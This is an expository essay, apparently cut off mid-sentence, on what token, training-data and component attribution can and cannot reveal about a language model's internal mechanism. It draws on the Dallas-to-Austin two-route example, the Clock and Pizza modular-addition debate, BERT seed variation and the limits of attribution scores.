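# What the tokens and training data a model relies on can and cannot show about its internal mechanism

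## What does it mean for a model to rely on something, and what would a mechanism be?

Interpretability is the study of why a trained machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. The problem arises because engineers choose a large language model's training procedure and data but do not write the program that the finished model runs. Training produces that program as billions of numbers with no documentation. To study it, researchers usually change something and see what happens to the output. They might delete a word from the prompt, remove documents from the training set, or switch off a part of the network.

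If researchers change some of a model's input tokens or training data and the output shifts, the output depended on what they changed. Researchers still disagree about whether this evidence also supports a description of how the model arrived at its answer, and about which experiments would support one.

Methods of this sort belong to post-hoc interpretation, which means explaining a finished model after training instead of building it to be understandable. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, prefer understandable-by-design models where those are feasible. But large language models have no known design of that kind, they point out, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. They also found little agreement on what an explanation is. They had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617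 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. (The authors checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are rough.)

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the training examples are the texts used to make those adjustments. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so the model uses the same ones for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an output, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

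Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that works in layers. For every token in the prompt, a transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, through the layers. Each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information at each position separately, which often includes retrieving stored facts. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of coming next.

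Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, write the residual stream after layer $L$ as a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ holds the vectors for the tokens as they enter, $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as layer $\ell$ receives it, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention heads have added their output. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. Because every part has its own term in the sum, a natural experiment is to delete one term and see what changes. Deleting an early term also alters many of the later ones, because each layer works on the total that the earlier layers left behind.

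### Reliance, and three ways to measure it

Behaviour is what a model outputs for given inputs, and anyone who can send prompts can study it. A mechanism is the step-by-step internal computation that turns an input into an output. Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections that they claim carries out a task. A model relies on a token, a training example or an internal part if removing or altering it would change the model's output.

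Attribution methods quantify reliance. Three research communities developed them more or less separately, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) describes all three communities' methods in one notation. A model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and internal parts $c_1, \dots, c_m$. It is trained on examples $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ and receives a prompt $x$ made up of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The output $f_\theta(x)$ is a number of interest, such as the logit of the token "Austin".

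Token attribution gives each token $x_i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$. (Zhang and colleagues call it feature attribution, because the same methods work on the pixels of an image.) Data attribution gives each training example $x^{(j)}$ a score $\psi_j(x)$, and component attribution gives each internal part $c_k$ a score $\gamma_k(x)$. The plainest way to compute any of these is to take the thing away and subtract:

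$$\phi_i(x) = f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x \text{ with } x_i \to b)$$

$$\psi_j(x) = f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_{-j}}(x)$$

$$\gamma_k(x) = f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x \text{ with } c_k \to r)$$

In the formula for tokens, $b$ comes from a baseline, a reference input that the method compares with the real one. In the formula for training examples, $\theta_{-j}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without example $j$. In the formula for internal parts, $r$ is the replacement value, the number or vector that the researcher puts in place of the part's own activation. This replacement is called an ablation, and the score can depend heavily on the choice of $r$.

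| Kind of attribution | What varies | What stays fixed | What the subtraction compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, $\phi_i(x)$ | One token of the prompt | Parameters and training data | One model on two prompts |
| Data, $\psi_j(x)$ | The training set and, through retraining, the parameters | The prompt, the architecture and the training procedure | Two models on one prompt |
| Component, $\gamma_k(x)$ | The activation of one internal part during the run | The prompt, the parameters and the training data | One model on one prompt, with and without interference |

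The row for data attribution deserves a second look. Retraining without an example produces a new set of parameters, and nothing guarantees that the new model computes its answer in the same way as the old one. The score compares the two outputs, and what goes on inside either model does not enter into it. (Retraining a large model once per training example is also far too expensive, so most practical methods estimate the effect instead. Influence functions, which use gradients for this, are the best-known case.)

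### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

All three scores amount to claims that the output depends on something. The inference at issue goes from such a claim to one about how the model works. Reasoning from a mechanism to dependences is fairly safe, because a proposed mechanism normally implies a set of dependences that a researcher can check. But several mechanisms may imply the same dependences, so inferring a mechanism from them is less safe.

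In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed it with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. It could also have used a shortcut, a learned association that leads from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin" without representing Texas.

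Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should lower the logit of "Austin" whichever route the model takes, and so should replacing "capital". Token attribution should therefore give "Dallas" and "capital" high scores under both accounts, so the scores give no reason to prefer one account over the other.

Data attribution doesn't distinguish the two routes either. A high score for a document stating that Austin is the capital of Texas could reflect the two-step route. But a document about Texas may well mention Dallas too, and training on it could have strengthened the direct association instead. The score measures how much the document affected the answer, so it could be high in either case.

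Component attribution at least measures the effects of parts inside the network. Suppose ablating one MLP block halfway up the network makes "Austin" much less likely. The block might be passing a representation of Texas to the later layers, or it might equally be where the shortcut is implemented. To tell which, a researcher has to find out what the block's activation represents and what the later layers do with it.

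To tell the two routes apart, we could find the pattern of activations that represents Texas and replace it with the pattern for California, without changing the prompt. A model that works only in two steps should then answer "Sacramento", while a model that uses only the shortcut should still answer "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues ran tests of this general type. They drew an attribution graph, a map of which internal features feed into which, and treated it as a hypothesis to check by intervening on the model. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one such check on the prompt "the opposite of small is". The researchers replaced the internal values that represented "antonym" with values for "synonym", and the model answered "little" instead of "large". For the Dallas prompt, they report an internal step that represents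 Texas and that they could manipulate. They conclude that the model does perform the two-step computation and that shortcut reasoning runs alongside it.

The model used both routes, which no one could have learned from a list of important tokens. But this result comes from one prompt on one model, and an attribution graph does not record the full computation. Barez and colleagues caution that such graphs may capture only a subset of what the model does, and that it is hard to show that this subset is enough to explain the behaviour.

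Shortcuts are not rare either. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, covers a good deal of work on them. Some of it found that attempts to edit a model's stored facts often failed because of "shortcut neurons", which link the first item in a chain of facts directly to the last. Other work found that models doing arithmetic without writing out the steps treated operations as if their order made no difference. These models did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when researchers shuffled the premises.

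In the arithmetic result, the model's behaviour alone was enough to rule out one mechanism, proper step-by-step calculation. Showing that a model does use a particular mechanism is much harder, because a different mechanism may pass the same test.

### Two views of attribution

Barez and colleagues draw a firm line between attribution and the study of mechanisms. In their classification an analysis counts as mechanistic only if it works on the model's internals and also intervenes on them, as opposed to just observing. They sort the field's methods accordingly:

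- Behavioural methods, such as benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs), establish what a model does.
- Input attribution, which includes token attribution, identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output.
- Concept-based methods look for human-understandable concepts in the activations. Probes, small classifiers that read a property off the activations, are one example. They reveal that the information is there, and it takes an intervention to learn whether the model uses it.
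- Mechanistic methods, such as circuit analysis, address how the computation produces the behaviour.

Data attribution meets neither of their two requirements. They write that it credits the behaviour entirely to the training data and ignores the internal computation. They then soften this considerably by adding that researchers increasingly analyse a model's internals to suggest where a behaviour came from, then use data attribution to check the suggestion. Some who developed influence functions for language models also meant them to complement mechanistic analysis by connecting the influence of data to particular components.

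Token and data attribution can provide causal evidence. Replacing "Dallas" and running the model again is an experiment, and so is retraining without a document. But these experiments establish facts about the prompt and the training set, and the mechanism lies somewhere between what the researcher changed and what they measured. Both methods fall short because they don't meet the requirement to work on internals, so Barez and colleagues' description of their ordering as a spectrum from correlational to causal evidence is slightly misleading here.

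Even an analysis that meets both requirements can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard showing that an intervention changes a behaviour as a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues begin by observing that all three kinds of attribution use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. Researchers have used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a player's contribution over all possible teams, to score input features, training examples and neurons. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the output from which tokens are present. Datamodels do the same with training examples, and COAR with internal parts. In each case the fitted coefficients are the scores.

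They therefore argue that researchers should study the three kinds together, since a fix for one will often carry over to the others. Second derivatives, for example, are common in data attribution but have rarely been used in component attribution. They also argue that each kind gives a partial view. Token attribution might show no reliance on a sensitive attribute even when component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

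Zhang and colleagues discuss the opposing view that the three fields did well by developing separately and should continue to do so. Each field has its own aims and natural points of comparison, such as model pruning for component attribution or selecting training data for data attribution. They grant that this makes methods easier to compare within each field, but they do not think it counts against sharing ideas across fields.

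This is a sensible research programme, and it is compatible with most of what Barez and colleagues say, but it does not close the gap in the Dallas example. Methods that share the same mathematics can still support different conclusions, because what the subtraction measures depends on what the researcher removed. Zhang and colleagues recount an example from token attribution, where eight prominent methods all amount to fitting a linear model that imitates the network for inputs close to the one of interest. The linear model can imitate the network very well without resembling anything inside it.

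Component attribution has a milder version of the same problem. COAR estimates the effect of removing several parts by adding up their individual scores, and Zhang and colleagues note that this leaves out the relationships between the parts. A mechanism consists mostly of those relationships. In the Dallas case, high scores for the part that represents Texas and the part that promotes names of capitals would not show whether the model combines the two to reach "Austin".

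## Can the same tokens and the same training data go with different mechanisms?

### Two ways to compute AND

In the Dallas example, nobody knew in advance which steps the model went through. It helps to look at a case where we can write out every step. Take two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that can each be 0 or 1, and an output that should be 1 only when both inputs are 1. Logicians call this operation AND. At least two formulas compute it:

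$$f(a,b) = a \times b \qquad\qquad g(a,b) = \max(0,\; a+b-1)$$

The formula $f$ multiplies the inputs. The formula $g$ adds them, subtracts 1, and puts 0 in place of any negative result. (Cutting off negative values like this is called a ReLU, and it is a standard operation in neural networks.)

| $a$ | $b$ | $a \times b$ | $\max(0,\; a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
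| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher starts from $a = b = 1$ and uses 0 as the baseline. Under both formulas, setting either $a$ or $b$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each input gets a score of 1. The Shapley value gives each input one half under both formulas. Integrated gradients, a method explained in the next section, does the same, even though it uses points between 0 and 1. The researcher can tell from these scores that the output needs both inputs, but not whether the network multiplied or added.

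The formulas do differ in the last row of the table, but that row's input, (0.5, 0.5), never occurs in the task. The counterpart in a language model would be a vector halfway between two token vectors. A researcher can feed such a vector into the model, but no prompt contains it.

For some pairs of formulas, even unusual inputs don't help. Consider

$$h(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a+b-1|$$

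$h(a,b)$ equals $g(a,b)$ for all real numbers, although $h$ takes an absolute value and an average where $g$ takes a maximum. One could reasonably object that $h$ is the same mechanism as $g$ in a different notation, and a similar dispute has arisen over real networks.

If an attribution method uses only a network's outputs for chosen inputs, it must return the same scores for any two networks whose outputs match on all of those inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017, call this implementation invariance and list it among the properties a good attribution method should have. The requirement is sensible if the aim is to describe the function a network computes, but a method that satisfies it cannot distinguish between two mechanisms for the same function.

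A similar argument applies to data attribution, which compares the outputs of models trained on different sets of examples. If two training procedures led to the same outputs for every possible training set, all their data scores would match, even if the trained models worked differently inside. The argument does not apply to component attribution, which intervenes inside the network. For example, a researcher can ablate the sum $a+b$ in a network that computes $g$, but not in a network that multiplies, because that network has no such part.

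All of this holds only if the networks agree at every point the method checks. How much trained networks with different mechanisms agree is an empirical question.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known case involves modular addition, which is addition that wraps around. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They used a random 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums for training and the rest to check that the networks had learned the rule.

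They compared two networks in detail. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. Model A was the same except that its attention was constant, so it always gave both tokens equal weight. Constant attention removes an easy way to multiply, because in ordinary attention a weight that depends on the tokens multiplies a vector that also depends on them.

Both models learned to add correctly, and in both of them training arranged the embeddings (the vectors for the 59 numbers) in circles. On each circle the number $a$ has the position

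$$E_a = (\cos w_k a,\; \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where $k$ is a whole number that fixes how far apart consecutive numbers lie. A network usually has several circles with different values of $k$.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described how a transformer could add numbers with such a circle. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock:

1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, at the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
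2. Add the angles. This takes multiplication, because the position of the summed angle depends on products of the coordinates of $a$ with those of $b$.
3. Compare the result with the position of every candidate answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

Their new proposal, the Pizza, works inside the circle:

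1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which is $\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices, one pair of opposite slices for each answer.
3. Find out which line the midpoint is on by doubling its angle. The network doesn't need to multiply for this, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLUs can easily produce absolute values.
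4. Compare the result with each candidate $c$. The logit is

$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The two logit formulas differ by one factor, which depends on the distance between the inputs. For $k = 1$, the Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both 20 + 20 and 5 + 35, which both equal 40. The Pizza gives it 1 for 20 + 20 but only about 0.03 for 5 + 35, because 5 and 35 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is almost at the centre. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both exactly at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

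#### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

The first test compared gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the logit fastest. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so its gradients for $a$ and $b$ should be the same. In the Clock, the gradient for $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, and it is 100% when they always point the same way.

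The other test measures how much the logit of the correct answer depends on $a-b$, as it should in the Pizza. The measure, called distance irrelevance, is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference explains almost all of the variation in the logit and near 1 if it explains almost none.

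| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (standard attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A looks like a Pizza on both measurements. Model B looks much more like a Clock, though perhaps not a pure one. Differentiating the Clock's logit formula gives a cosine similarity of $\cos w_k(a-b)$ between the two gradients, which averages to zero over all pairs. An exact Clock should therefore score close to 0%, but Model B scored 33%.

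Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles by keeping only two dimensions of the embeddings. With one circle left, Model A still answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza predicts. Model B's accuracy did not vary with $a-b$. With each of Model A's three main circles isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

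The 75% figure shows how this sort of evidence can mislead. If nobody had thought of the Pizza, a researcher might have taken the Clock for a decent approximation of Model A and attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

#### Why this doesn't contradict the general argument

Most of these measurements use only outputs and their gradients with respect to the input embeddings, yet they distinguished the two networks. This is consistent with implementation invariance because the networks compute different functions. Both networks give the correct sum the highest logit, so their answers match, but their logits and their responses to small changes in the embeddings differ. A test that records only whether the answer changes when a token is replaced would give the same result for both. The finer tests distinguished them for the same reason that (0.5, 0.5) distinguished the two formulas for AND.

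Zhong and colleagues also had two candidate algorithms written out in advance, so they knew where the predictions would differ. Without these candidates, no one would have inferred an algorithm from a list of logits. Even a very good fit does not identify a single circuit. They prove that any symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of two angles $x$ and $y$ contains the factor $\cos\frac{x-y}{2}$, so a family of circuits can produce the Pizza's pattern. They therefore define the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by a particular circuit.

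"The Clock and the Pizza" does work out the circuit in one case, a simpler network that adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two hidden layers. The algorithm was read off the network's weights. For one of the circles, the circuit used 44 units in the first hidden layer, and their combined output closely followed a cosine of twice the angle, as the Pizza requires. Removing the second layer's ReLU left accuracy at 100%, so it was unnecessary. This is much better evidence about mechanism than the logits of Model A, because it shows what individual parts of the network contribute.

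#### How often each algorithm appears

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and standard to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. As the share of standard attention increased, the learned algorithm switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher share. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

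Architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues also got a Pizza network with standard attention and a width of 1,024, after several attempts. Most of the networks that solved the task fitted neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out sums, only about 34% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms unexplained.

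### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute the conclusion that these networks solve the task in fundamentally different ways. They think Clocks and Pizzas are both versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The theorem lets us identify, for example, a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainder for 7 is 3, the number must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If the remainder for 13 is 10, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset.

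The number 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with their circles. A neuron that follows one circle responds to numbers that lie close together on it, a group they call an approximate coset. Neighbours on one circle lie far apart on another, so a few circles together leave only one answer.

They show that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. If the network picks $m$ values of $k$ at random, and

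$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by more than $\delta m$. For $n = 59$, five circles are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads by a tenth of its maximum score. They trained networks with many different moduli and found that the number of circles did grow roughly logarithmically.

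The theorem explains why these networks need so few circles, but it is less helpful for deciding between the Clock and the Pizza, because it assumes that the logits are a sum of terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is the Clock's formula, which lacks the Pizza's extra factor.

The definition of an approximate coset is also very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a sine wave will satisfy their theorem about cosets. Their argument therefore depends mostly on their experiments, which tested whether neurons follow sine waves. They replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers and found that accuracy usually held up. In the first layer, simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in the sum $a+b$.

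They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of linked points. Programmers can implement breadth-first search with different data structures, and the compiled code will look different, but the algorithm is the same. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features their algorithm uses. On this account, Zhong and colleagues were right about the circuits, and the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm.

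#### A stronger claim

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that networks with constant attention use the same representations as networks with standard attention, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their starting point is that neurons in the first hidden layer mostly compute $\cos(w_k a + \phi^L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi^R)$ before the ReLU. The phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the neuron responds to most. If the phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons for one circle together encode the sum of the two embeddings, which forms the Pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons encode the two angles separately, and their activations lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the Clock's circle cannot appear at this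 stage.

They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the first-layer values for one circle from each. Both plots showed a flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Nobody had previously reported a Pizza disc in a Clock. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that the inputs that activated each neuron most had very similar distributions under both kinds of attention.

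This is serious evidence against the original description of the Clock, because a network that had already added the angles before its hidden layer should not have a disc there. But whether the two kinds of network are nearly the same depends on the measurement. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues retested gradient symmetricity over every combination of inputs and candidate answers and found that some networks with standard attention overlapped with those with constant attention. No cutoff on gradient symmetricity or distance irrelevance separates the two groups perfectly. Yet the distance between the two distributions was 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which the researchers label a "very strong difference", compared with about 0.21 on distance irrelevance and only about 0.03 on the neurons' preferred inputs. All of these differences were statistically significant.

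Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons that responded directly to the sum $a+b$, but only in networks with standard attention. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. The multiplication in the Clock's second step would then still play some role, but a much smaller one than Zhong and colleagues proposed. Zhong and colleagues used strong weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero, and trained on all examples at once. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used far weaker weight decay and small batches, so their new networks are not exact replications.

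#### When do two mechanisms count as different?

McCracken and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to levels of description, an idea from the neuroscientist David Marr. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical implementation of that procedure. Two networks can match at one of these levels and differ at another. All the networks in this debate solve the same problem, modular addition, and almost any two networks have different parameters, so comparing them at either of those levels is not very informative. The useful comparisons are at the levels in between.

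A reasonable way to decide whether to distinguish two mechanisms is to ask which predictions we would lose by treating them as one. If we treat Clocks and Pizzas as versions of one abstract algorithm, we can still predict roughly how many circles a network will learn. But we can't predict that Model A, reduced to a single circle, will fail on numbers that lie opposite each other while Model B will not. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of damage to the network therefore needs to distinguish Clocks from Pizzas. The formulas $g$ and $h$ agree on all inputs, so treating them as one would lose only predictions about interventions on their intermediate steps. Someone who never intends to intervene on those steps has no practical reason to distinguish the formulas.

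We therefore need to specify a level when we talk about "the model's mechanism". This makes it harder to count the mechanisms that fit a given set of scores, but we still can't infer the mechanism from the scores. For example, the scores for AND don't show whether the model multiplies or adds, and those are different procedures on most ways of counting.

### Same data, different random seed

The Clock and Pizza mechanisms mostly came from networks with different attention. A stricter comparison keeps the architecture and the training examples fixed and varies only the random seed, a number that controls the random choices in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

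In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same sentence pairs from a large collection called MNLI. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task, which here was judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

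By the usual standard, the 100 models behaved almost identically on new examples from MNLI. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models agreed on about 93% of the labels on average.

McCoy and colleagues next tested the models on HANS, a set of examples on which shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all of its words. This often works on ordinary examples, but it wrongly implies that "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor". On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the models. On all the examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails and word order is not preserved, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

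The models must have differed internally in a way that ordinary test examples hardly revealed. As with the Clock and the Pizza, inputs outside the usual range exposed the difference. This purely behavioural evidence shows that the 100 models computed different functions and suggests that some relied on word overlap more than others, but it does not identify the computation in any of them. Even the best models were barely better than chance on the hardest category, so the results do not establish that they had learned grammar and the others had not.

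*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) later compared the parameters of the five best and five worst of these models on the word-overlap examples, testing mixtures of two models' parameters along the straight line between them. If all the mixtures perform well, the two models lie in the same basin, a region of parameter settings with low error. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing the 100 models by basin gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by their accuracy on these examples. This makes it less likely that the spread in accuracy was just noise in the test. However, we can't tell what steps a model performs from knowing which basin it is in.

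Some differences between runs are mostly due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for two sizes of BERT on a task of recognising paraphrases. For the smaller size, the best 15% of runs on one set of test examples were only 0.09 percentage points above average on another, so most of their apparent advantage was luck with the particular examples. The larger model varied much more from run to run, and most of that variation reflected real differences in performance. A small gap in ordinary test scores is therefore weak evidence that two models work differently. McCoy and colleagues' results show that equal scores are also weak evidence that two models work alike.

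Image models can show the same pattern. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. One model, fine-tuned only on random squiggles, usually transferred the skill almost perfectly to letters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, but one of its five seeds did much worse. Another model, fine-tuned on handwritten characters, did much worse with two of its five seeds. No other combination of model and training data showed such a difference between seeds, and five seeds are too few to estimate how common these failures are.

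How much the seed matters also depends on the training setup. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked 14 statistics of the parameters during training, such as their average size. On modular addition, 40 runs with different seeds took several different routes, and some learned the rule thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. On a standard image-classification task, all 40 runs followed the same route. When Hu and colleagues removed two stabilising features from the image model, its runs began to diverge. Changes that stabilised training on the arithmetic tasks made those runs' routes more alike. The study compared paths through training, and two networks could take different paths to the same mechanism.

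Variation between seeds makes data attribution harder in practice. Suppose a researcher removes one example from MNLI, fine-tunes BERT again, and finds that accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rises from 10% to 50%. The missing example might be responsible, but McCoy and colleagues saw differences of that size between runs on identical data. Averaging over many runs would reduce this noise, but the score would then describe the example's effect on a collection of models, some of which may work differently from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

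## What do scores for input tokens show?

Another limitation of token attribution is that even networks that give different outputs can receive the same scores. How much we can learn from a score depends on how the method computes it.

### Four ways to compute a score

The simplest method takes the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly:

$$\phi_i^{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

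Each token enters a language model as a vector, so the gradient has one number for each coordinate of that vector. Researchers combine these numbers, for instance by adding them up. A gradient can be close to zero even for a token that matters a great deal. For example, once a film review contains plenty of praise, the model's rating may have levelled off (known as saturation), so slightly more or less praise makes no difference.

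Occlusion is the subtraction from the first section: the output for the real prompt minus the output after replacing the token with a baseline.

Integrated gradients starts from a complete baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i^{\text{IG}}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

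This reduces the problem of saturation, since the path also passes through points where the output has not yet levelled off.

The Shapley value adds the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. For a prompt of $d$ tokens,

$$\phi_i^{\text{Sh}}(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

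where $x_S$ is the prompt with only the tokens in $S$ present. A prompt of 20 tokens already has about a million such subsets, so SHAP, the best-known implementation, has to approximate the sum.

Suppose a model rates a review as positive ($f = 1$) depending on whether it contains the word "great" ($a = 1$) and the word "superb" ($b = 1$). One model needs both words, so it computes AND, $f = ab$. Another is satisfied with either, so it computes OR, $f = a + b - ab$. For a review that contains both words, with a baseline of 0, the scores are:

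| Method | AND: scores for $a$ and $b$ | OR: scores for $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Deleting "great" changes the first model's answer but not the second's, yet integrated gradients and the Shapley value give both models the same scores. Occlusion gives them different scores, but under OR it scores both words zero. Someone could easily conclude from this that the model ignores both words, when its answer depends on at least one of them being present.

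### A score of zero with a slope of −1

Things can go wrong even with a single input. The function $f(x) = x(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Take $x = 1$ as the real input and 0 as the baseline. The slope at $x = 1$ is $1 - 2x = -1$, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the output by about the same amount. Integrated gradients gives

$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 1 - 1 = 0$$

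because the positive slopes in the first half of the path cancel the negative slopes in the second half. Occlusion and the Shapley value also give $f(1) - f(0) = 0$.

The function $x(x-1)$ also gets a score of 0, as does a function that is 0 everywhere. At $x = 1$, the previous function is falling, $x(x-1)$ is rising with slope $+1$, and the zero function is flat, so nobody could tell from the score how the output changes there. The score correctly shows that the outputs at 0 and 1 are equal, but that doesn't mean the output is insensitive to $x$.

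### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties that the field has usually counted as strengths:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the model's output on the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a distribution over many inputs).
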